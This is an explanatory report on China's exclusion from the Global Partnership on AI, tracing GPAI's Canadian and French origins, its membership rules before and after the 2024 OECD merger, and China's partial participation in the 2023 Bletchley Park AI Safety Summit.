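# China's exclusion from the Global Partnership on AI and the growth of rival AI governance forums

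## The forums and terms needed to follow the story

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a group of governments and experts, launched in June 2020, that tries to guide the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence. In July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body made up mostly of wealthy market democracies. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists 46 countries and the European Union as current members. They include the United States, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but not China, which was not a founding member either.

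GPAI was an early example of how governments have dealt with AI since 2020, largely in groups whose members they choose rather than in bodies open to every state. Many of these groups do not include China, though some do. China has responded with its own forums, including the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it and other states founded by treaty in Shanghai in July 2026.

GPAI was a Canadian and French idea, though retellings often simplify the history by saying that Washington built it to keep China out. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint statement on AI in June 2018, and the Prime Minister of Canada later published a proposed mandate for an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence", meant as a global reference point for research and good practice. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding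 Members*, a reprint of the launch press release, traces GPAI directly to the joint statement. The United States at first refused to join and joined only at the 2020 launch.

Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so it is also an oversimplification to say that Britain shut China out. China took part in some sessions and not others. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China among the countries. The declaration deals mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. In its announcement, the UK government (2023) specifically named the United States and China together among the nations that had agreed to the declaration.

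### The OECD, the G7, the G20 and the United Nations

Four older institutions turn up again and again, and China's position is different in each.

The OECD has 38 member countries, which compare policies and write shared standards on subjects from tax to privacy. Ambassadors from those countries sit on its Council, which oversees the work and adopts the standards. China is not a member but is one of five "Key Partners", along with Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. According to the OECD's *Members and partners*, Key Partners join policy discussions in OECD bodies and take part in its regular surveys. So Chinese officials can speak in some OECD meetings but have no seat on the Council. Becoming a member is slow because the Council must first decide whether to open talks, and OECD committees then examine the candidate's laws and practices against the OECD's standards and practices.

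The G7 is smaller and much looser. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It grew out of the 1973 oil embargo as a place for rich countries to discuss economic crises, and its members still produce just under half of the world's output, as Malay Mail (2026) noted. Russia joined in 1997, making it the G8, but the others suspended Russia in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. China has never been a member. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France's action in the G7* describes a group with no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, united by democracy, human rights and free markets. Diplomats call governments that see one another as sharing such values "like-minded". The country holding the yearly presidency hosts the summit and decides which outsiders to invite. For 2026,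 France invited India, South Korea, Kenya and Brazil, among others.

The G20 brings together the G7 countries and the large emerging economies. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, counts 21 members: nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. The countries include China, India, Russia, Indonesia and South Africa. The G20 began discussing the digital economy at the 2016 Hangzhou summit, under China's presidency, so China was involved in its digital policy work from the start.

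The United Nations has 193 member states, including nearly every recognised country. China and the United States are both permanent members of its Security Council, and either can veto the Council's decisions.

### Coalition forums and universal forums

A coalition forum is an international group whose host or existing members decide who may take part. A universal forum is open to every state, and the United Nations is by far the most important one.

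The United Nations also has conditions for membership. Article 4 of its Charter opens membership to all "peace-loving states" that accept the Charter's obligations and that the organisation judges able and willing to carry them out. The procedure, set out in the UN's *How a State Becomes a UN Member*, starts with an application to the Secretary-General. Nine members of the Security Council must then vote in favour, with none of the five permanent members against, and the General Assembly must approve by two thirds. Any one permanent member can therefore keep an applicant out. The UN is still universal because any state may apply on the same terms and almost all of them joined long ago. A UN debate on AI therefore includes almost every state from the start, without anyone having to decide whom to invite.

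GPAI, the OECD and the G7 are coalition forums. The G20 looks less like one because its membership is broad and had been fairly settled for years, but events in 2025 and 2026 showed how much influence the host has over who attends. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in South Africa, then announced that it would not invite the South African government during its own presidency in 2026 (statement archived by the G20 Research Group, University of Toronto). *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported in October that the American list for the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December left out South Africa and added Poland. *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026) reported in early December that the heads of several international organisations were also missing from the guest list. South Africa is still formally a member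 of the G20, but because no treaty underlies the group, a member that isn't invited has little recourse.

A coalition forum, as defined here, can include or exclude China. China belongs to the G20 and was a guest at the Bletchley summit, and both are coalition forums. Forums that China sets up can be coalitions as well. Whether a given group admits China has to be checked case by case.

### Treaties and declarations

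A treaty binds the states that accept it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four tests for one: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. Signing is usually only the first step. A state normally takes on the obligations when it later ratifies the treaty, a formal act that often needs its parliament's approval. If the treaty allows it, a state that was not an original signatory can accede later, with the same legal effect as ratifying. Whether an agreement is binding does not depend on how many states can join it. Some treaties are open to all states and others only to a defined few, and all states can also agree to a text that is not binding.

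Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aims and taking on no legal duties. But whether a declaration is legally binding depends on what the parties intended, and some declarations are treaties. The UN guide gives the example of Britain and China's 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. The Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* adds that states do not generally sign and ratify declarations. News reports often say, as shorthand, that countries "signed" the Bletchley Declaration, but the document just lists the countries represented, and no ratification followed or was needed.

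The OECD makes a similar distinction. Its Decisions are legally binding on every member that does not abstain when the Council adopts them. Its Recommendations, which include its main text on AI, are not binding but carry a political commitment. Governments that adhere to them are expected to do their best to put them into practice.

### The principles of 2019

That text is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first AI standard agreed between governments. More than fifty experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society worked on the ideas in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and the Council adopted the result on 22 May 2019. Forty-two countries signed up at the start. According to an OECD presentation, they were the 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.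 The OECD now counts 47 adherents.

The Recommendation has two halves. The first contains five principles for everyone who builds, deploys or runs AI systems:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should get enough information to challenge its output.
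- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their working lives.
- Those who build and run AI systems should answer for how the systems work, keep records that make decisions traceable, and manage risks at every stage.

The second half recommends, in general terms, that governments invest in research, support the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, keep their rules adaptable, prepare workers for change, and cooperate across borders, including on technical standards. The Recommendation names no banned uses and sets no thresholds or penalties, and many of its clauses are qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate" or "where feasible".

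The principles reached China through the G20. Japan held the presidency in 2019, and its trade and digital ministers hosted their counterparts in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD vote. As the meeting opened, The Japan Times (2019) noted that AI was on a G20 agenda for the first time and that China and Russia, which were both taking part, had not signed up to the OECD's version. In the ministers' statement (G20, 2019), all the members committed to a "human-centered" approach guided by a set of G20 AI Principles, which the statement describes as non-binding and "drawn from" the OECD Recommendation. The G20's leaders, including China's, welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later that month.

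China agreed to more on values than one might expect, but its commitment on policy was weaker. Under the principles annexed to G20 (2019), those who build and run AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", including freedom, privacy and internationally recognised labour rights. The annex does not define "democratic values", so governments with very different political systems could each interpret the phrase in their own way and accept it. The G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note" of the recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a text without endorsing it. That wording applied to all members, so it does not show which of them wanted the softer verb.

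The two texts have also diverged. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the Recommendation more broadly in May 2024, with generative AI in mind. The revised version says that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and it addresses misinformation that AI amplifies. Neither passage is in the 2019 annex. China endorsed the older wording in a G20 document, which did not make it an adherent to the OECD Recommendation. This matters because GPAI requires new members to adhere to the Recommendation, which expressly invites countries outside the OECD to do so.

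It is fair to doubt whether non-binding principles change anything. The OECD's 2024 review concluded that adherents were putting the Recommendation into practice and that it remained a useful reference for national policy, but the OECD was assessing its own work. Better evidence is that the European Union, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), the United States and the United Nations have all used the OECD's definition of an AI system in laws, frameworks or guidance. Wording from a non-binding text can therefore become part of a binding one, which is one reason for a government to want a place in the drafting.

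### The main forums compared

The table lists the forums introduced so far, each under the name of its AI text if it has one. "In" means membership for the standing bodies, adherence for the OECD Recommendation, and a place on the list of participating countries for Bletchley.

| Forum or text | Year | Convener | China in? | United States in? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 1945 | Founding states, at San Francisco | Yes | Yes | The Charter is; other texts vary |
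| OECD Recommendation on AI | 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | OECD Council | No | Yes | No |
| G20 AI Principles | 2019 | Japan, as G20 president | Yes | Yes | No |
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | Fifteen founders, after a Canadian and French proposal | No | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No |
| G7 digital ministers' declaration | 2026 | France, as G7 president | No | Yes | No |

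## How the Global Partnership on AI was founded without China, and who may join

### The Canadian and French proposal

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and made AI one of its themes. On 7 June, the day before the leaders' summit, Canada and France called for an "international study group" on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a group of government experts and people from science, industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent staff. Its members would work independently, track developments in AI and try to foresee the effects on citizens. A task force would recommend the details by the end of the year. The statement does not mention China and sets no conditions for taking part.

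By December the group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its model was the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Any UN member can join the climate panel, and China belongs to it, so a close copy would have been open to China. Under the mandate that Canada's Prime Minister published that month, the new panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request to "guide AI policy development", and would take geopolitical developments and cultural diversity into account.

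Five months later, on 16 May 2019, Canada and France introduced political conditions in a draft text that participants would have to accept, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Few governments would object to most of its ten shared values, such as closing digital divides or earning public trust through data protection. But the eighth would commit participants to promote and protect democratic institutions, the free market, freedom of the press and space for civil society, which a one-party state that censors its press could hardly accept in good faith.

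The announcement that accompanied the draft, the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), lists Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union as having expressed interest by then. It does not list the United States or China. Canada and France planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August.

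They missed that date because the United States, a G7 member, would not support the plan. Negotiations went on through the autumn, and by November the project had a new name, the Global Partnership on AI. Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) described the plan at that stage. A council that included ministers would oversee panels of public and private experts, research centres in Paris and Montreal would support the panels, and the OECD would act as secretariat.

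Even Japan, which had expressed interest in May, was hesitating. Its vice minister for innovation policy, Koichi Akaishi, told Science|Business that the idea was "not so clear" and wondered whether UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, might serve instead, since its members come from all over the world. French president Macron was less interested in such a broad forum. At a conference in Paris on 30 October, he said that the field could not be left to private companies or to "some governments that don't share our common values". He named no government, but the remark shows that France wanted a group of like-minded countries well before the United States agreed to join one.

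### Why the United States refused, then joined

Washington's objection was about American companies. Simonite (2020) reported in the WIRED article *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* that the White House saw the body as needless bureaucracy that might slow AI development by being too cautious. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, worried that the group could be "too heavy-handed" and thought it would repeat work at the OECD, whose AI principles the United States had already endorsed. The fear looks exaggerated, because the partnership's advice would not have bound governments or companies. But it wasn't baseless, since legislators sometimes borrow from non-binding texts.

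Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs, raised the matter in Washington in December 2019 with Michael Kratsios, the American chief technology officer. O later told WIRED that China was using facial recognition to strengthen its security apparatus, and that governments needed common rules "if you don't want a Chinese model in western countries". The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) presented this as a warning that the American refusal would help China export its authoritarian approach. O's quoted words are a little narrower, since they concern what might take hold in the West, but he clearly meant the argument for an administration that was already imposing sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

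The United States changed its position on 28 May 2020, when Kratsios and a White House colleague led an online meeting of G7 technology ministers. Kratsios cited China as a main reason. In an Associated Press story, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), he accused China of "twisting technology" at the expense of civil liberties and wanted democracies to respond with common principles. He gave much the same explanation in Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*.

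Kratsios also wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. According to the Hungarian government's *Artificial intelligence can serve democracy*, which summarises the article, developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia tend to adopt the agency's standards as policy. The White House therefore wanted its allies to do more at the agency. Kratsios compared the new partnership to earlier American efforts to contain China's influence over 5G networks.

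Washington had also won a concession. Kratsios said American officials had "worked very hard to make clear" that the group would neither set standards nor make policy, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). This directly addressed Parker's complaint. It is hard to tell how much O's argument contributed to the US decision to join, because the administration could now join a harmless body and publicly present it as a check on China.

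Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) also gives two motives: the United States wanted to shape the group from inside and to create a coalition that would isolate China. It adds that American membership led to the change of name, since the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. But the planners were already using the new name in November 2019, six months before the United States joined, so if Brookings is right about the motive, Canada and France must have changed the name in advance to persuade the United States to join.

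The partnership began work on 15 June 2020, the date on GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), though some reports put the launch on 28 May, when the G7 ministers met. The fifteen founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They promised to support AI that respects human rights, fundamental freedoms and "our shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD Recommendation. Four working groups would deal with responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The experts would also study how AI could help against COVID-19. The founders now aimed to bridge "the gap between theory and practice", having dropped the 2018 ambition to guide policy.

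### Did anyone turn China away?

There appears to be no public record that China applied to join, that the founders formally invited it, or that members refused it. The nearest thing to an invitation is one line in an article on a Canadian technology site, *Ethical AI Initiatives from Canadian Business, Government, Concerned Individuals* (Rickwood, 2019). Mounir Mahjoubi, O's predecessor as French digital minister, presented the panel at a G7 conference in Montreal in December 2018, where he reportedly said that it would include G7 and EU members and that "China will be invited to join". Rickwood gave no source for this.

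The official record of the same conference suggests the opposite. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Le premier ministre annonce un investissement dans l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), Mahjoubi invites researchers, companies, international organisations and countries "qui partagent nos valeurs" (that share our values). Both accounts could be accurate, since membership was still unsettled and a minister may well speak more freely on stage than in a press release. But if France meant to invite China, the plan had probably lapsed by May 2019, when the draft declaration asked participants to protect a free press.

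China was "excluded" only in a limited sense. The founders chose one another and then set conditions that China would have found hard to meet. They never barred China by name, and GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describes membership as "open to all countries". A country's absence alone is weak evidence that it was excluded. Peru and Romania adhered early to the OECD Recommendation and are not in the partnership today, yet nobody describes them as excluded.

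China's case differs because the United States, the most powerful member, had by its own account joined partly to oppose China. India's press saw the group the same way from the first day. The Quint's *India Joins US, EU in Global AI Group* called it notable for China's absence and reported that it was seen as a counter to China. After that, Beijing had little reason to apply, regardless of the formal rules.

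### How the entry rules became stricter

Those rules were at first easier to satisfy than they are now. A country had to show that it accepted the values in the OECD Recommendation, either by adhering to the Recommendation itself or by endorsing the same principles as copied into an annex of the partnership's terms. China had already accepted very similar wording through the G20, so endorsing the annex would have been only a small further step.

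Members then decided by a two-thirds majority, and GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) kept that rule. The partnership had 29 members shortly before it merged with the OECD's AI work. If all of them had voted, 20 votes would have been enough to admit a new member, and the United States would have needed nine other members to vote with it to block one.

Members wanted evidence beyond an applicant's promises. GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021) contains a committee's guidance for judging candidates. The committee suggested that members consult Freedom House's scores for political freedom, two indices of democracy, an index of how governments use AI for surveillance, and measures of technical skill. Applicants were also to describe their laws on digital surveillance, online content restrictions and access to public services, in no more than 150 words in total. The committee set no minimum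 score on any index, so members could consider the scores but were not bound by them.

The merger in July 2024 brought in the present rules, which the OECD sets out for new applicants:

1. The government sends an expression of interest to the OECD secretariat, which it may do at any time. After a preliminary examination, it may receive an invitation to fill in an application form and to take part in some meetings while members consider its case.
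2. It adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI.
3. It demonstrates "a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", both at home and internationally.
4. It shows that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute to the work.
5. It commits to annual dues of EUR 20,000.
6. The existing members receive the application form as submitted and decide by consensus. If they approve, the country and the OECD exchange letters to complete the admission.

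A new member has to go on meeting the conditions in steps 2 to 4 after it joins.

| | Under the 2022 terms | Since the 2024 merger |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the values | Adherence to the OECD Recommendation, or endorsement of the same principles in the partnership's terms | Adherence to the OECD Recommendation |
| Decision on new members | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Who can block an applicant | More than a third of those voting | Any single member |
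| Yearly payment | An equal share of the secretariat's budget, about EUR 54,000 by 2024 | EUR 20,000 for members outside the OECD |

The lower fee made it easier for poor countries to join, as the organisers intended, but the other changes made it harder for a controversial country to do so. Those other changes apply only to new members. Under the concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024), every existing member was brought in automatically, including any that had accepted the principles through the annex but never adhered to the Recommendation itself.

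### A Chinese application and the Saudi precedent

If China applied today, it could easily afford the dues, and it has plenty of AI experts to nominate. Adhering to the Recommendation would be a larger step than endorsing the G20 version, because China would also have to accept the advice to governments, which the G20 only "took note" of, and the passages that the OECD added in 2024. But China accepted the phrase "democratic values" in 2019 and could probably do so again.

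Governments would disagree about whether China meets the human rights condition. Chinese officials could point to their country's AI regulations and its proposals for international cooperation. Other governments would bring up facial recognition and mass surveillance, as O did. No court or scoring system exists to settle such a dispute, so each member would decide for itself.

China would then need every member's consent, so a single objection would block its application. The application would almost certainly fail, because the United States has openly described the partnership as a way of countering China. When Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) covered the merger, officials did not comment on whether China might join. Members could offer China less than membership, since they may admit a country to their main working body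 as an observer or invite its ministers to discuss a particular subject. But they would need to agree on that too, so one determined opponent could probably block it.

Saudi Arabia joined through the same procedure. Ministers from the member countries welcomed it and Malta on 20 February 2026, when they met in New Delhi alongside the India AI Impact Summit. A week earlier, the Government of Malta's *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) had announced that Malta's application had succeeded. Malta is a democracy in the EU but not the OECD, and its admission raises no question about values. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy with no elected national parliament. Freedom House, whose scores the 2021 guidance recommended, rates both Saudi Arabia and China "Not Free".

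The Saudi government presented its entry as recognition of its work on AI policy. Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the country's data and AI authority, announced in New Delhi that Saudi Arabia was the first Arab member. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) added that the kingdom had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI policy database, the third-highest number in the world. These submissions are good evidence of a "proactive role" but weaker evidence that the country's approach to AI is grounded in human rights, because a government can submit policies without changing how its police use AI.

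In applying the values test, members evidently don't require an applicant to be a democracy. The founders' reference to democratic values was always a little loose, since one of them was Singapore, which the same party has governed since before independence. In their summary of the New Delhi meeting (GPAI, 2026), the Singaporean and South Korean co-chairs described growth "on the basis of shared values" and left out the word "democratic".

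The Saudi decision has at least two possible explanations. Members may read the human rights condition as being about a country's AI policies, and may have sincerely judged that Saudi Arabia met it. Or they may apply the condition leniently to a country they want as a partner, one with money to invest and good relations with Washington. The published summary gives no reasons, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth, and members may have had different motives.

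On either explanation, China's political system alone no longer convincingly accounts for its exclusion. Saudi Arabia's admission shows that an authoritarian state can join if no member objects, but at least one member would very likely object to China.

### Why GPAI struggled

The partnership excluded China but still had disputes among governments that regarded one another as like-minded. These disputes caused its worst problems, and the first was about the group's purpose.

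Many of the experts who joined expected to make policy recommendations, in line with the 2018 mandate. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, insisted that policy belonged to officials with a formal mandate and that the experts should produce practical tools. The 2022 terms adopted the governments' position. Under them, the partnership would concentrate on applying AI principles and would not develop "high-level AI norms or policy" or work on national defence. Brookings considered confusion over the experts' role the partnership's most basic problem and blamed it for frustration among the experts and "a dearth of useful outputs". The confusion arose partly because Kratsios had insisted, as a condition of American membership, that the body make no policy.

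Canada and France also kept a great deal of control. Their national centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the working groups and organised the expert meetings, so other members felt little ownership of the project. Brookings thought the two founders had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership and had accepted the OECD's help mainly for convenience.

That arrangement made money harder to raise, because a government can't easily pay into a centre that belongs to another government. In the early years, the organisers attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, such as lent staff. Income was therefore unpredictable, staff came and went, and early momentum faded. The 2022 terms introduced equal shares. At about EUR 54,000 each, 29 members would have provided roughly EUR 1.6 million a year for the secretariat. Canada, France and later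 Japan would have paid for their own centres. Brookings estimated that a new international body would need at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

The crisis was over the secretariat, which the OECD hosted under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year trying to negotiate a replacement and failed, so they extended the old agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024. A working group, which initially had 18 members, met five times between January and May and narrowed the choice to two options. The partnership could keep its structure and find a secretariat elsewhere, or combine with the OECD's own AI programme and keep its name.

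Members chose the second option in March. Macron and Trudeau discussed the partnership privately during the G7 summit in Italy in June. The final text then went to ministers, who had until 28 June to object, two days before the hosting agreement ran out.

Ministers announced the merger on 3 July 2024 at a meeting in New Delhi hosted by India, which held the chair. The new partnership began with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part. All participants have equal rights in its decisions, whether or not they belong to the OECD, and their citizens can apply for jobs in the secretariat. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined later, bringing the number of countries to 46.

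The merger solved the financial problem by passing most of the cost to the OECD. The eight member countries outside the OECD each contribute EUR 20,000 a year, or EUR 160,000 in total. Most of the rest comes from the OECD's core budget, to which its 38 members already contribute. In return, Canada and France gave up much of their special position, although their centres, like Japan's, still have seats on the steering group that prepares decisions.

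### What it has produced, and what China missed

GPAI's record before the merger is thin. Its working groups wrote reports and ran applied projects, and one of them presented a draft roadmap on AI and climate change at COP26 in 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Le ministre Champagne participe au Sommet de Paris du Partenariat mondial*. In the same years, governments and companies paid more attention to the work of the OECD's separate expert network on a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project for tracking AI incidents. Brookings regarded GPAI's growth from 15 to 29 members as its clearest success. That growth was a real diplomatic achievement, but it is an odd main result for a group founded to do practical research.

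The partnership now puts out more under its name, though much of it continues OECD work. The New Delhi summary lists a database of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents, and a catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy. Members also want more AI developers to use a system for reporting how they follow a voluntary G7 code of conduct. The OECD was already building a policy database in 2019, before the partnership existed, so it is hard to say what the merger has added. The largest new item may be a policy toolkit that members are developing with countries outside the partnership.

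China lost very little from its exclusion before 2024. The partnership made no rules, had little money and avoided norms and defence, the subjects on which Chinese participation would have mattered most. Chinese researchers could have applied to join the expert groups, because under the 2022 terms experts served in a personal capacity, could nominate themselves and did not have to come from a member country. They did have to support the partnership's shared values. China's political loss was probably greater than its practical one, because the United States had helped to establish the idea that democracies should work on AI among themselves.

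Exclusion has put China at a greater disadvantage since the merger. The combined body approves reports, guidance and frameworks, and Brookings expected its work to feed directly into the OECD's recommendations. Governments have already copied the OECD's definition of AI into their own laws, and they could do the same with its incident categories or reporting forms. Chinese companies that sell abroad might then have to follow rules based on terms that Chinese officials had no part in choosing.

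That remains possible, and the partnership is only one of several forums that develop such terms. But India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, unlike China, can now object to a draft before the partnership approves it.

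## The Bletchley Park summit: who was in which session, and why it was held outside the UN

Three years after helping to found the Global Partnership without China, Britain invited China to part of its own AI summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in backing the Bletchley Declaration. The next day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with AI companies to test new models before release.

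### The dispute over the invitation

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised that Britain would host a summit on AI safety later that year. His *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) described the plan without naming any guests. The early plan apparently left China out. The Financial Times reported that the government at first described the summit as only for "like-minded countries". Air Street Press, an investor's blog, gave the same account while arguing that democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government.

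By September the plan had changed. On the 18th, the state-owned China Daily complained in *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). China's invitation became public the next day. In LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023), foreign secretary James Cleverly justified it on the grounds that China was one of the leading nations in AI. The timing was awkward because the press had just revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. Deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden told the Financial Times that there could be no "meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China", but that the government was still "working through" what part China would play.

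The loudest objection came from Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, who wrote to him in October asking him to withdraw the invitation. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes her arguments. She said that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, that the concerns behind Dowden's own decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network should also have guided the guest list, and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, another former Conservative leader, thought the government's stance smelled of appeasement.

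Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pressed for a tougher line on Beijing, disagreed with them and called the invitation broadly good news. He accepted that Chinese officials might learn what everyone else was doing and then go their own way, but he didn't want to exclude them before talks had begun.

Sunak replied on 26 October in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. His AI minister, Viscount Camrose, gave a more practical reason in City A.M.'s *UK minister*, saying that a world with one method of ensuring safety in China and another everywhere else would not be safe.

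Truss's point about broken promises mattered less than it seemed, because the declaration contained very little that China could break. Seely's worry about what Chinese officials might learn was more serious, and the government had already planned for it. On the day of Sunak's speech, Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would take part in the first day but would not be invited to the second. Dowden broadly confirmed this on 1 November, telling Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join".

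China's attendance was uncertain until the last moment. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chip exports on 17 October, and President Xi Jinping launched a Chinese initiative on AI governance the next day. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was keeping open the option of withdrawing late. Sunak admitted that he couldn't be completely certain China would come.

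### The first day and the declaration

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, who shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, at the opening session. Wu said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, and he defended the open release of AI models. Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the first remark as a reference to the chip controls. He said that anyone who saw the two countries coming together on AI had missed the larger picture, in which Washington had declared "something close to economic war on China" (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). The Chinese delegation also called for developing countries to be better represented in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at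 summit*.

The guests then divided into roundtables, four on the risks of frontier AI and four on what companies, governments, international bodies and scientists should do about them. The official guest list, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent.

One of the academy's researchers, Yi Zeng, chaired the roundtable on sudden advances in what AI can do. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records his group's warning that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has released it openly. This is hard to reconcile with Wu's defence of open release on the same day. But the summary covers participants from many countries, so it is not evidence of a split within the Chinese delegation. Participants in another session agreed that existing models posed no existential risk, but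 thought the evidence was too weak to rule out that future ones might. They also raised the possibility of pausing some kinds of frontier development.

In the declaration itself, the governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether someone intended it or not. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They then made four main commitments:

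- to identify the risks that worry all of them and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks as AI improves;
- to develop their own policies in proportion to the risks, including safety tests, public expertise and more openness from companies;
- to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety;
- to keep talking, bring in further countries and meet again in 2024.

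These are commitments to study and consult. The governments accepted that their approaches might differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They created no institution to monitor compliance and set no deadlines apart from the next meeting. China and the United States could therefore both back the declaration without changing any laws. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had said in eNCA's *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* that the event was not designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation.

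The declaration still had some value because it was more specific than the G20 principles that China accepted in 2019, which dealt with fairness, privacy and accountability in fairly general terms. At Bletchley, China and the United States both endorsed the concern that the most advanced systems might escape human control or help people carry out attacks. In his closing speech, Sunak recalled that some people had told him not to invite China and others that he would never reach an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He was right that an agreement was possible, though this one was easy to reach.

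### The second day and the testing agreement

On the second day, Sunak was to meet a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan reconvened her international counterparts to agree next steps, according to the programme published on 16 October (UK Government, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

Sunak's track had two sessions. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023), he would use the first to discuss priorities for the next five years with the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining online. Company leaders, academics and civil society groups would attend the second, which had testing on its agenda.

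| Session | Who took part | Result | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November, plenary and roundtables | All delegations, with companies and researchers | Bletchley Declaration, backed by 28 countries and the EU | Spoke at the plenary and backed the declaration |
| 2 November, ministers' track under Donelan | Ministers from the visiting countries | Discussion of a scientific report that 29 countries and the EU supported | Supported the report; says that its vice minister attended a ministerial meeting |
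| 2 November, Sunak's first session | A small group of leaders and senior ministers, and the UN | Discussion of priorities for five years | Not among the announced participants |
| 2 November, Sunak's second session | Leaders, AI companies and some outside experts | Testing agreement among ten countries, the EU and ten companies | Not on the list |

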